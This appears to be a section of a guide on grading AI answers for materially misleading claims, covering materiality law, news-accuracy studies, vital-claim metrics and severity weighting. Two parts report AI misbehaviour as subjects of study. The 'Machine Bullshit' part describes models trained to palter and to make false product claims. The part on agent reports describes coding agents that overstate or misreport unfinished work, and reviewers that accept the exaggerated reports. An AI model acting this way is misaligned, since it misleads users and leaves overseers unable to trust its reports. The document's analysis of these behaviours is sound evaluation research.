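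Accountants have also learned not to judge materiality by size alone. In 1999, staff guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned against treating errors below 5% as automatically immaterial, because a small error can turn a reported loss into a profit. In the savings example, overstating the £49 penalty by £400 would still leave repaying ahead by £51. If the true penalty were £490, overstating it by £20 would reverse the advice. The user would lose only £10 by following it, which is a reason to deduct few points for the error, but the error would still be material. International accounting rules also treat obscuring information the same way as omitting or misstating it. An answer that mentions the right penalty only once, in the middle of its eleventh paragraph, may therefore be materially misleading.

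Some of this doesn't carry over to AI answers. TSC's shareholders all faced the same vote, but people ask a chatbot the same question for different reasons, and the grader often has to guess what the user is deciding. The law also considers what else the investor could know. According to LexPlug's *TSC Indus., Inc. v. Northway, Inc*, a summary for law students, an omitted fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. A chatbot's user may have only the answer. The user in the savings example knows that the penalty is 90 days' interest and could work out that £700 is impossible. But people ask such questions to avoid doing the sums, so the grader should assume that many would accept the figure.

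The U.S. Supreme Court also resolved doubts in the shareholders' favour, partly because management controls the document's contents. Graders have less reason to resolve doubts in one direction when a score compares models, since false alarms distort the comparison just as missed errors do. The Court also let judges settle materiality without a trial only if reasonable minds could not differ, and it found none of the omissions in the TSC case that clear. Graders could borrow this rule instead, by labelling an error "disputed" when careful people disagree about it.

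### The errors in answers A and B

The user has to decide whether to repay the card now or wait six months. The table applies the test to all six false claims in the two answers.

| False claim | What the reader would believe | Could it change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| A: the penalty is £700 | Repaying now loses £200 (in truth it gains £451) | Yes |
| A: the bank's savings rates are below average | Other banks pay more | No, the user's own rate is 4% either way |
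| A: the year the bank was founded | The bank is older or younger than it is | No |
| B: the year the bank was founded | The same | No |
| B: the number of branches | The bank has more or fewer branches than it does | No, unless the user has to withdraw in person |
| B: the number of customers | The bank is larger or smaller than it is | No |

Answer A therefore has one materially misleading claim and answer B has none. These labels apply only to this decision. If the user had asked where to put next year's savings, A's claim about the bank's rates would be materially misleading as well as a logical error, because it could lead them to choose a worse account.

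### True statements that mislead

Suppose another answer contains only this: "Withdrawing now means paying a £49 penalty and giving up £100 of interest. If you wait, you'll have £5,100 in six months." Every claim is true, so factual precision is 100%. But a reader would conclude that waiting would leave them £149 better off, because the answer leaves out the £600 of card interest.

For omissions like this one, the grader reverses the deletion test by adding a missing fact and asking whether the reader's choice could change. Adding the £600 could change it, unlike adding the history of the bank. The grader needs a list of candidate facts, which can come from an expert, the user's documents or other models' answers to the same question.

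The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) contains real examples, collected with the BBC, from AI answers about the news. In one, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, but left out the source's explanation that only 29 of the events had enough data to judge. A reader would think that climate change had intensified about 11% of the events, when the figure was 86% of those that scientists could assess.

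Selective emphasis is harder to catch because the important fact is present. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI car salesperson describing a used car that has engine misfires and a history of minor accidents. The answer mentions the misfires, but it lists them under the heading "Potential", among five selling points, and suggests that they may be an easy fix for someone handy. A grader who checked only for missing facts would pass this answer, but a reader asked afterwards to name the car's main drawback might well not mention the engine.

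An answer can mislead by leaving out a small piece of context. In an answer about why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, Perplexity, an AI search service, attributed a remark to a "commentator" without mentioning that the person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance. "Commentator" may be a fair description, but the reader would take the remark for an outsider's view.

Vague wording causes trouble at step 2, because readers disagree about how probable "may" and "likely" are. In one of Liang and colleagues' shopping tests, a customer needed a television with HDR, a feature that improves contrast. The product information didn't show whether any of the three televisions had it, but the assistant replied that two were "likely" to have it. A grader can ask readers to estimate the probability that, for example, the second television has HDR. If most say 80% and the evidence doesn't support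 any estimate, the wording has misled them.

### *Machine Bullshit* and the dispute over intent

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Liang and colleagues apply the idea to language models and divide it into four main categories. The table summarizes their definitions and gives two results from the shopping tests for each category, which are how much more often it appeared after a certain kind of training and its estimated effect on how well shoppers' choices served them. A more negative effect means more harm.

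| Category | Meaning | Increase after training | Effect before training | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive text with no substance | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers and unnamed authorities | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | Literally true statements that mislead | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

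The training was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Here the ratings reflected the user's immediate satisfaction. In the tests, a shopper who could see only the prices asked which of three products had a certain feature. The assistant had more information than the shopper, and the experimenters controlled what information it had about the cheapest product.

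Before the training, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where the information didn't specify it, and in 11.8% of cases where the product lacked it. After the training, these figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. More than 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction rating.

The model hadn't simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues also asked it directly whether the product had the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then calculated a Bullshit Index:

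index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's belief and what it told the shopper. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly do. The training raised the index by 0.285.

The index can't replace the materiality test because it doesn't measure how a claim affects the reader. A model that says the penalty is £700 because it believes so gets a low index, but the error still costs the user £451. A model that consistently claims the opposite of what it believes also gets a low index, and only the sign of r distinguishes it from an honest model.

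The last two columns of the table are more useful here. They give regression estimates of how much worse a shopper's choice turned out when an answer contained one category, holding the other three fixed. Empty rhetoric, the closest of the four to padding, did no detectable harm. Paltering became the most harmful category after training, ahead of plainly unsupported claims. A metric that checks only whether statements are true would miss much of that harm. However, the result comes from two small models in an artificial shop, and a regression can't fully separate the effect of misleading wording from the effects of other differences between the answers.

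Liang and colleagues label as paltering one answer to a customer who asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The trained model recommended a $268 machine as the cheapest option that "may" meet the requirement. The product information didn't specify that machine's filter, while a $302 machine definitely had a HEPA filter. A customer with allergies who took the recommendation to save $34 could end up with a vacuum cleaner that was useless to them.

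A second set of tests, with 2,400 scenarios and 100 assistant roles, covered larger models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering raised its empty rhetoric by 20.9% and its paltering by 11.5%. When the instructions asked models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, all four categories became more common. Newer models have since replaced the models tested, so the figures are poor evidence about current assistants, but a builder can reuse the test design.

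People found the categories hard to apply. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each of 30 answers on each category. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. One likely reason is that the participants saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply. Someone who doesn't know about a car's engine trouble can't tell that an answer has hidden it. Graders should be given the relevant facts, because they need them for step 3 of the materiality test.

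The automatic grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, matched the majority of participants on 70% of answers for paltering and 90% for unverified claims. When at least 80% of participants agreed, it matched them every time. In a second study, 300 people read the grader's reasoning first and agreed with the grader 89% to 96% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced these participants.

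Researchers disagree about whether a model can bullshit. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argue that the word describes the intent of a model's designers, because the model has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which aims to mislead people about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which is merely indifferent to truth. Liang and colleagues attribute intent and belief to the model, by which they mean the outcomes it favours and how it represents the facts. Their instructions to the automatic grader define paltering as statements that "intentionally" omit context, so grading requires guessing a motive from the text.

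A metric for readers can leave that word out. The user loses £451 whether the £700 came from a misreading, indifference or an attempt to keep money in the account. The U.S. Supreme Court defined a material fact without deciding how much fault makes a company liable, and the Federal Trade Commission doesn't require an intent to deceive. Intent, or whatever corresponds to it in a model, matters more to the developer fixing the problem. Better information can correct an honest mistake, but a model that has the right figure and gives another needs different training. A developer can measure this separately by asking the model directly, as Liang and colleagues did.

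### How journalists judged answers about the news

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study with the BBC, is one of the largest efforts to have people apply a standard of this kind. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" In every request, each broadcaster asked the assistant to use its reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks.

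The study had 271 journalists rate the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They considered whether:

- the facts and any direct quotations were accurate
- the cited sources supported the claims
- the answer distinguished opinion from fact
- it added opinions that readers would attribute to the broadcaster
- it gave a non-expert enough context to understand the issue

On each point, the journalist could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and the right label, and a central team rechecked the data.

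Of 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had some issue. These percentages exclude the 353 answers to local questions that journalists also rated. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with significant issues, based on the published counts.

| Assistant | Accuracy (excluding quotations) | Context | Sourcing | Any significant issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
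| ChatGPT | 20% | 10% | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 23% | 15% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 13% | 72% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

Gemini had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracies, although it looks by far the worst in the last column. Most of its problems were with sources. It often credited a broadcaster without linking to anything.

That difference matters for the 45% figure. The toolkit describes a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user, but only the accuracy question used those words. The general rule required a material or significant impact on the aspect being assessed. A true answer with no sources could therefore have a significant issue without giving the reader any false belief. Across all four assistants, 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy or quotations and 14% had significant problems with context. Between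 20% and 34% of answers therefore had at least one of these problems, depending on the overlap. This range is probably closer than 45% to the share that could mislead a reader about the news.

Even that isn't quite the share of materially misleading answers as defined here, because many people who ask about the news have no decision to make. When ChatGPT told a Finnish broadcaster in May 2025 that Pope Francis, who had died, was still pope, the reader gained a false belief but probably did nothing differently. For such questions, step 1 can use a substitute for the decision, such as what the reader would tell someone else or how they would vote. A builder who uses a substitute should say so in the report, since it makes many more errors count as materially misleading.

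The results varied widely by question. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A test with more fast-moving stories would have produced a higher overall rate. The organisers chose the questions well in advance, which excluded some of the newest stories, and did not intend them to trick the assistants.

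The review had weaknesses too. Each answer seems to have had one main rater whose work others checked, rather than the two independent raters needed to calculate a kappa. The checks concentrated on issues that journalists had flagged as significant, so they were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers. But they knew their own reporting well and spent far more time on the answers than a user would. Some reported that a single response took them several hours.

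The BBC's own results had improved since an earlier round, with significant issues falling from 51% to 37% of answers. The full study doesn't appear to have been repeated in 2026, and the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) provides more recent evidence on a narrower question. The US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Rejecting a known falsehood is a different skill from summarising a tariff dispute, so these results can't show how far the 45% has fallen.

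### When materiality depends on the reader

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began publishing a benchmark in 2026. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks in which its staff put the same 22 questions to leading models every day. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood in any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

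Asking daily helps because an answer can be materially misleading one day and correct the next, so a single test may miss the error. The errors about the four nations raise a harder problem because the same omission can harm one reader and not another. An answer that gives England's prescription charge without mentioning England is fine for a reader in Leeds but wrong for one in Glasgow, where prescriptions are free. Critics can fairly object that whether an answer is materially misleading depends on who reads it, so no single label can be right.

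Whether a claim is misleading can depend on who reads it, but that doesn't make grading arbitrary. The grader can describe the reader before looking at the answer, using everything the user wrote and nothing else. If the user mentions Glasgow, the grader judges the answer for someone in Scotland. If the question gives no location, the grader can judge the answer for each UK nation and record who would be misled. About five in six people in the UK live in England, so a grader who gave a single label based on the typical reader would pass an answer that is right for England but misleads readers elsewhere in the UK.

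The amount of text needed to prevent an error also matters. Adding "in England" takes two words, so there is little excuse for leaving it out, but a full account of the rules in all four nations might be padding for most readers. Similarly, there is no way to tell from the savings question whether the user has other money for emergencies, but the answer can state the assumption that they do.

Graders should consider vulnerable readers separately, because a reasonable adult may ignore an exaggerated health claim that a frightened patient would act on. If a product serves patients, the grader should follow the Federal Trade Commission and ask what a reasonable patient would believe. Graders will still disagree about some errors even when they have the same reader in mind. They can record which errors all of them consider material and which only some do, and a reader test like the one for padding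 can help with the disputed ones.

### Reports that agents write about their own work

An AI agent often ends a task with a report on what it has done, and the reader usually has to decide whether to accept the work, check it further or send it back. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes many reports that made unfinished or faulty work look good.

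This is one observer's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, and with long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. Greenblatt says these tasks aren't typical use and probably make the problems more frequent. Some people told him overselling was less of a problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In one case, Greenblatt asked an agent to change a program so that it could handle tasks without waiting for each to finish and users could interrupt it. The agent wrote new versions of most functions, but the program didn't use them by default. The agent also added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent wrote that "all sync versions remain for backward compatibility", meaning that the old functions were still there.

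That sentence was true, but a reasonable reader would think that the program now worked in the new way and kept the old functions as a fallback. The program still worked in the old way. The sentence was materially misleading because anyone who knew this would send the work back instead of accepting it.

Omissions were common too. An agent setting up computers ran a script that printed errors, then reported that the task was done. Another showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample from a set of test questions without mentioning that the questions revealed part of the answer. When he asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the flaw immediately.

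A grader can check for material omissions by asking the agent, after it has delivered its report, whether it completed every instruction and whether it knows of any problems. Anything important that is in the reply but not in the report may be a material omission. The check won't find problems that the agent hasn't noticed or won't admit. Greenblatt has not seen these models tell a direct and obviously deliberate lie in such reports, though one sometimes output a required statement that it had finished when it hadn't. He suspects that training has rewarded the models for appearing to succeed, but says that in many cases he can't tell this apart from a lack of ability.

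A second model can review the work, but the agent's report may mislead it. In Greenblatt's experience, reviewers sometimes accepted exaggerated accounts, and they missed cheating more often when their instructions didn't say what kind to look for. A safer approach is to give the reviewer just the original instructions and the finished work, have it list what is complete and what is missing, and then show it the agent's report. Each mismatch between the list and the report can then go through the four steps, the first of which is the decision to accept or reject the work.

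Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year. He was less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to check. For such work, the grader may be unable to complete step 3, and should then record that the truth is unknown instead of labelling the report harmless.

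## Scoring the claims that answer the question

Many questions involve no decision, so the test for materially misleading claims is hard to apply to their answers. Someone who asks who wrote the song "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" probably won't act on the reply, but an answer with the wrong names is still useless. For such questions, a grader can look for the *vital claims*, the ones a response needs to answer the question at all.

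A claim's importance to the question is separate from the harm it would do if wrong. Naming the wrong songwriter is a vital error that harms almost nobody. An error can also be dangerous without being vital. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reply to "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?" that also gives the number to call, 119. The number doesn't answer the question, so a metric limited to vital claims would not count a mistake in it, even though the mistake could lead to someone's death. The £700 penalty in answer A is both vital and harmful.

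### Nuggets

Scoring the essential facts separately is an older idea than today's language models. In the early 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed a way to grade programs that answered questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" with passages from news articles. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, describes a trial with 25 questions and eight systems. NIST then used the method in the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, its series of evaluations for search technology.

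For each question, an assessor listed *nuggets*, facts that a response either contains or doesn't, and marked as vital those that any good definition must include. Later work calls the rest "okay". The assessor then read each response and marked the nuggets it contained. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the vital nuggets were his acting career, his accident and his treatment. One response included the first two, so its recall was 2/3. It also included an okay nugget, his activism on spinal cord injury.

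Precision was harder to calculate because assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a response. Voorhees used length instead. Each nugget in a response, vital or okay, earned it an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. A response within its allowance had a precision of 1, and for a longer one

precision = allowance ÷ length

The final score treated recall as five times as important as precision:

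F = 26 × precision × recall ÷ (25 × precision + recall)

The response about Reeve is well within its 300-character allowance, so it scores 0.68. The okay nugget doesn't increase recall, but it adds enough to the allowance to cover its own length. Including such facts therefore has little effect on a system's score, while padding beyond the allowance lowers it.

### Vital precision, vital recall and two flags

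Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, bring this distinction into claim-checking. A language model reads the question and the claims from an answer, then labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" without considering whether it is true. A false reply can still be vital. If someone asks how many planets there are, "nine" is the claim that answers the question. Their metrics, called VITAL, include

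vital precision = supported vital claims ÷ all vital claims in the answer

vital recall = vital nuggets that the answer contains ÷ all vital nuggets for the question

The nuggets come from reference documents rather than from the answer. There are also two yes-or-no flags. A *wrong-claim flag* marks any answer with an unsupported vital claim, and a *missing-fact flag* marks any answer that lacks a vital nugget.

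In the savings example, the advice depends on four facts: the card interest avoided (£600), the savings interest lost (£100), the penalty (£49) and the lack of any charge for repaying the card. The table treats these facts as vital and adds a version of answer B that leaves out the penalty.

| | Answer A | Answer B | B without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 85% | 85% | 84% |
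| Vital precision | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3/3 |
| Vital recall | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Wrong-claim flag | Yes | No | No |
| Missing-fact flag | Yes | No | Yes |

Correcting the founding year in A would leave its vital precision at 75%. But vital precision still depends on how the extractor splits the text. If it split A's card-interest claim into three true ones (the rate, the balance and the period), vital precision would rise to 5/6, or 83%, and the wrong-claim flag would stay on.

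### Changing one key fact

To test the metrics, Wanner and colleagues built a dataset called VITALERRORS from 6,733 questions. About 3,000 have a single answer, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then produced two altered versions, one that omitted the most important information and one that falsified it. In the falsified answer to the question of which tribe Geronimo belonged to, "Apache" becomes "Sioux" in the first sentence and the rest is unchanged.

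The table gives the results for single-answer questions. The rows for the flags show the percentage of answers flagged.

| | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Wrong-claim flag | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Missing-fact flag | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore, the share of all claims that the evidence supports, by only 6 points, but it lowered vital precision by 24. Most of the difference comes from how many claims each score counts. An unaltered answer had about 22 claims, so one false claim lowers FActScore by 4 or 5 points. Only about four of those claims were vital, so one false vital claim lowers vital precision by more than 20. The false claim was usually near the start of the falsified answers, where average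 precision was only about 60%, and precision rose as later claims diluted the false one.

### False alarms

The wrong-claim flag caught 89.5% of the falsified answers, but it also fired on 45.0% of the unaltered ones. Some of those flags were probably correct, since GPT-4o must have got some of the questions wrong. If all of them were false alarms, the flag would be hard to use. For example, if one answer in ten had a wrong key fact, the flag would fire correctly on about 90 of every 1,000 answers and falsely on about 405, so only 18% of the flagged answers would have the error.

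The flag would also understate differences between models. An answer with a wrong key fact is only 44.5 percentage points more likely to be flagged than one without, so if two models' true error rates differed by 10 points, their shares of flagged answers would differ by about 4.5 points.

Graders may find vital claims harder to check than other claims. Niwa and colleagues had people label 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Among the claims that people could settle as true or false, 22% of those that directly answered the question were false, the same share as for supplementary claims. But all six models they tested as fact-checkers were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the direct answers, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them. This may partly explain why unaltered answers in VITALERRORS had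 a vital precision 10 points below their FActScore.

A builder should therefore choose a grader by its accuracy on vital claims. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy in that test, 74.6%, but on direct answers it scored 67.0%, below GPT-5.1's 70.7%. The overall figure mostly reflects accuracy on supplementary claims, because there were about two and a half times as many of them as direct answers.

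Labelling importance and checking truth in separate requests also helps. The grader needs the question to judge importance, but seeing the question and the full answer can distort its judgement of truth. The small open model LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw only the claim, the date and the relevant evidence. When it also saw the question and the answer, it labelled 93% as supported, although it was told not to treat the answer as evidence. The results for the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, changed much less.

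People can recheck the flagged claims, and this costs less if they check only the vital ones. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three people's judgements. At that price, checking the four or so vital claims in a typical VITALERRORS answer would cost about $32, compared with $168 for all 22 claims.

### Open-ended questions

VITAL worked less well on open-ended questions. Falsifying a key fact lowered vital precision from 82.7% to 75.4%, a drop not much larger than FActScore's, from 83.6% to 78.8%. VITAL flagged a wrong claim in 73.8% of falsified answers, but also in 52.7% of unaltered ones.

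In a biography, it isn't clear whether someone's job matters more than their birthplace or their achievements. GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims as vital in an average open-ended answer, compared with 4 in a single-answer one. With more vital claims, each false one has less effect on vital precision, and there are more chances for a false alarm. The reference documents also produced about 10 vital nuggets per question, and few one-paragraph answers contain all of them. The missing-fact flag fired on 87.2% of unaltered answers and 91.2% of those with the key fact removed, so it was almost useless for detecting the removal.

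One way to handle such questions is to require enough facts from a list rather than all of them. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this in GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. If a question asks which dishes use an ingredient, the main check might be whether the answer names at least two of seven listed dishes. Naming more earns some extra credit, and naming a dish that isn't on the list has no effect. GAMUT has at least one such list for 86% of its questions.

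GAMUT sorts its checks into "answer-critical", "valuable" and "context", with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Within each group,

score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

On the four vital facts in the savings example, the formula gives answer A (3 − 2) ÷ (3 + 2) = 20%, because A contradicts the true penalty. The full answer B scores 100%, and a version of B that omits the penalty scores 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. Vital recall is 3/4 for both A and the shortened B, so it can't distinguish them.

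Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. Its answers contradicted 4.1% of the checks and missed 29.2%. Some omissions came from failing to recognise the object in the photograph, and the model's score rose to 73.7% when the question named it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers, but using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge produced the same ranking, so favouritism in the judging doesn't seem to explain the result. However, Gemini had also drafted the lists of facts before people revised them, and the lists may still lean towards facts that Gemini tends to mention.

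### Finding what an answer leaves out

In VITALERRORS, removing the key fact from single-answer responses left FActScore and vital precision almost unchanged. The wrong-claim flag appeared slightly less often than on the unaltered responses (42.2% against 45.0%), because shorter responses contain fewer claims that can be marked wrong. A model trained only to avoid that flag could learn to leave out the key fact.

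An answer may have no vital claims left. After GPT-4o removed the songwriters from its answer about "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", the remaining claims covered the album, the tempo and the song's success. Vital precision is then 0 ÷ 0, so a builder needs a rule for this case. The sensible rule is to count the answer as a failure.

Vital recall does respond to omissions, falling from 52.4% to 27.5% when GPT-4o removed the key fact. The share of answers flagged as missing a key fact rose only from 54.3% to 68.1%, partly because more than half of the unaltered answers were already flagged. Nearly a third of the edited answers were not flagged, but some of those may still have contained the key fact if GPT-4o followed the example in its instructions. That example edits an answer to the question of whether air or water vapour is denser. The edited version drops the opening sentence, which gives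 the answer, but still ends by saying that water vapour is less dense than air.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure omissions on a sliding scale instead of dividing facts into vital and okay. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and salience (how central it is to the topic). The formulas are

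importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

weighted recall = importance of the facts covered ÷ importance of all the facts

where α and β set how much each rating counts. A fact counts as covered only if a careful reader who had nothing but the answer would be confident that it was true.

Suppose the list for the savings question has the four vital facts, each rated 5 for both relevance and salience, and two background facts, each rated 3 for relevance and 2 for salience. With α = β = 1, each vital fact has an importance of 2 and each background fact 0.75. An answer that omits only the penalty, a vital fact, has an ordinary recall of 5/6, or 83%, and a weighted recall of 7.5 ÷ 9.5, or 79%. An answer with only the four vital facts has an ordinary recall of 67% but a weighted recall of 84%. Weighting puts the better answer ahead, but the gap is small, and an answer could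 still make up for omitting the penalty by including enough background facts.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of long-answer questions. The models covered the few most important facts better than the full list. When the list contained only the most important fact, ranking by salience alone worked about as well as using both ratings. For the full list, relevance mattered more. However, the two ratings overlap, because the grader's instructions define salience as importance for answering the question, which is close to relevance.

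Jafari and colleagues also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and one of the other sets, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The precision figures are also suspiciously low. They range from 6% to 14% for biographies, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that more than 90% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies were correct. Jafari and colleagues used different and mostly weaker models, but most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted, so the search probably missed much of the evidence. A list of needed facts drawn from the documents it found would have the same gaps.

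### Who decides what is vital

At TREC, one NIST assessor decided which nuggets were vital for each question, and some of the choices were odd. The only vital nugget for the F-16 fighter jet was that the first ones were built in 1974. A system that described the aircraft well but left out that date scored zero. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) found that at least half of the systems scored zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005.

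They asked nine more people to label the same nuggets. Ranking the systems by each person's labels gave an average correlation of about 0.9 with the official ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 is what chance would give. One person's labels may therefore be good enough to compare systems over many questions, but they are less reliable for a single answer.

Lin and Demner-Fushman propose weighting each nugget by the number of assessors who call it vital, divided by the highest such number for any nugget on that question. For AARP, an American organisation for older people, "largest seniors organization" had a weight of 1.0, "30+ million members" had 0.8, and the fact that volunteers do most of its work had 0.2. With these weights, the number of questions on which at least half of the systems scored zero fell to 17, 23 and 27. Adding a second assessor produced most of the improvement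 in agreement about rankings, but reducing the zeros took about five assessors.

Annotators agree more when the question they are asked has a definite answer. Niwa and colleagues asked annotators whether a claim, shown on its own, would stand as a full or partial answer. By that test, "I do not know" directly answers a question about Japan's capital, but the year Tokyo became the capital does not. When two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, both agreed with the original importance label 96% of the time. Only 25% of the claims in the dataset directly answered the question.

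Language models can also write the lists, as GPT-4o did for the 2024 TREC track on answers written from retrieved documents. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's lists and grading ranked systems much as human assessors did, but agreed with them less well on individual questions. Models were also stricter than the assessors about whether an answer contained a nugget. Wanner and colleagues used the same software, so this strictness may explain some of the missing-fact flags on unaltered answers. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) favours having people control the list and a model do the matching.

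A model can also label the same claim differently depending on the other claims in the answer. GPT-4o labelled the claim that the duo wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" for Whitney Houston as "okay" in the unaltered answer but "vital" in the falsified one. When the songwriters were missing from the answer, it raised the release year from "less important" to "okay". Two answers can therefore get different scores for the same claim. A builder can prevent this by setting the list of vital facts before anyone reads the answers, then matching each answer's claims to it.

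Niwa and colleagues' test needs adapting for questions that ask for advice. In the savings example, only "repay now" or "wait" could stand alone as an answer, so the penalty would not count as vital. The grader should instead start from the correct advice and identify the facts it depends on. People may disagree about whether some of these facts are vital, such as the absence of a charge for repaying the card. Answers A and B both get that fact right, so removing it from the vital facts would lower A's vital precision from 3/4 to 2/3 and leave B's at 100%. If a grader removed the penalty instead, A would also score 100%, and both flags would stay off.

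## Weighting errors by their consequences

Labeling the early-withdrawal penalty "vital" keeps it in the score, but doesn't determine how much worse an error about the penalty is than an error about the year the bank was founded. To compare answers with different mixtures of errors, a builder gives each error a severity weight and then combines the weights.

### The translators' scale

Translation reviewers already weight errors by severity. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for both human and machine translation, a reviewer marks each error, names its type (such as a mistranslation or an omission) and chooses a severity. A common set of weights is 0 points for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Some machine-translation researchers use a variant in which a minor punctuation error counts for 0.1 points and only passages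 too garbled to match with the original count for 25.

Long answers need new definitions of minor, major and critical errors. An error can count as minor if it wouldn't change the reader's decision, which the test for materially misleading claims can check. Other errors are major or critical depending on the size of the likely loss. For a question about household money, someone building the measure might class an error as critical if it is likely to cost the reader more than £100.

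In the savings example, the false claim about the £700 penalty then counts as critical, because it costs the user £451, and the other five false claims are minor. Answer A scores 25 + 1 + 1 = 27 points and answer B scores 3, although both had a factual precision of 85%.

Any such boundary lets a small difference in consequences cause a large difference in score. An error that costs the reader £99 gets 5 points, while one that costs £101 gets 25. Graders will disagree most about errors near the boundary, and each of those disagreements moves the score by 20 points, as much as 20 minor errors would.

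### When the weights decide the ranking

Counting all errors equally is itself a choice of weights, and it is harder to defend than using 1, 5 and 25, even if those numbers are arbitrary. It is more useful to ask whether the choice of weights affects the result.

For answers A and B it doesn't. Each has three errors, and one of A's is critical, so B scores better whenever a critical error costs more than a minor one. The same reasoning works for whole systems. Let T be a system's total number of errors, H the number that are major or critical, and C the number that are critical. With weights m for minor, M for major and K for critical errors,

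points = m × T + (M − m) × H + (K − M) × C

If one system has lower values of T, H and C than another, it ranks higher under any weights that rise with severity.

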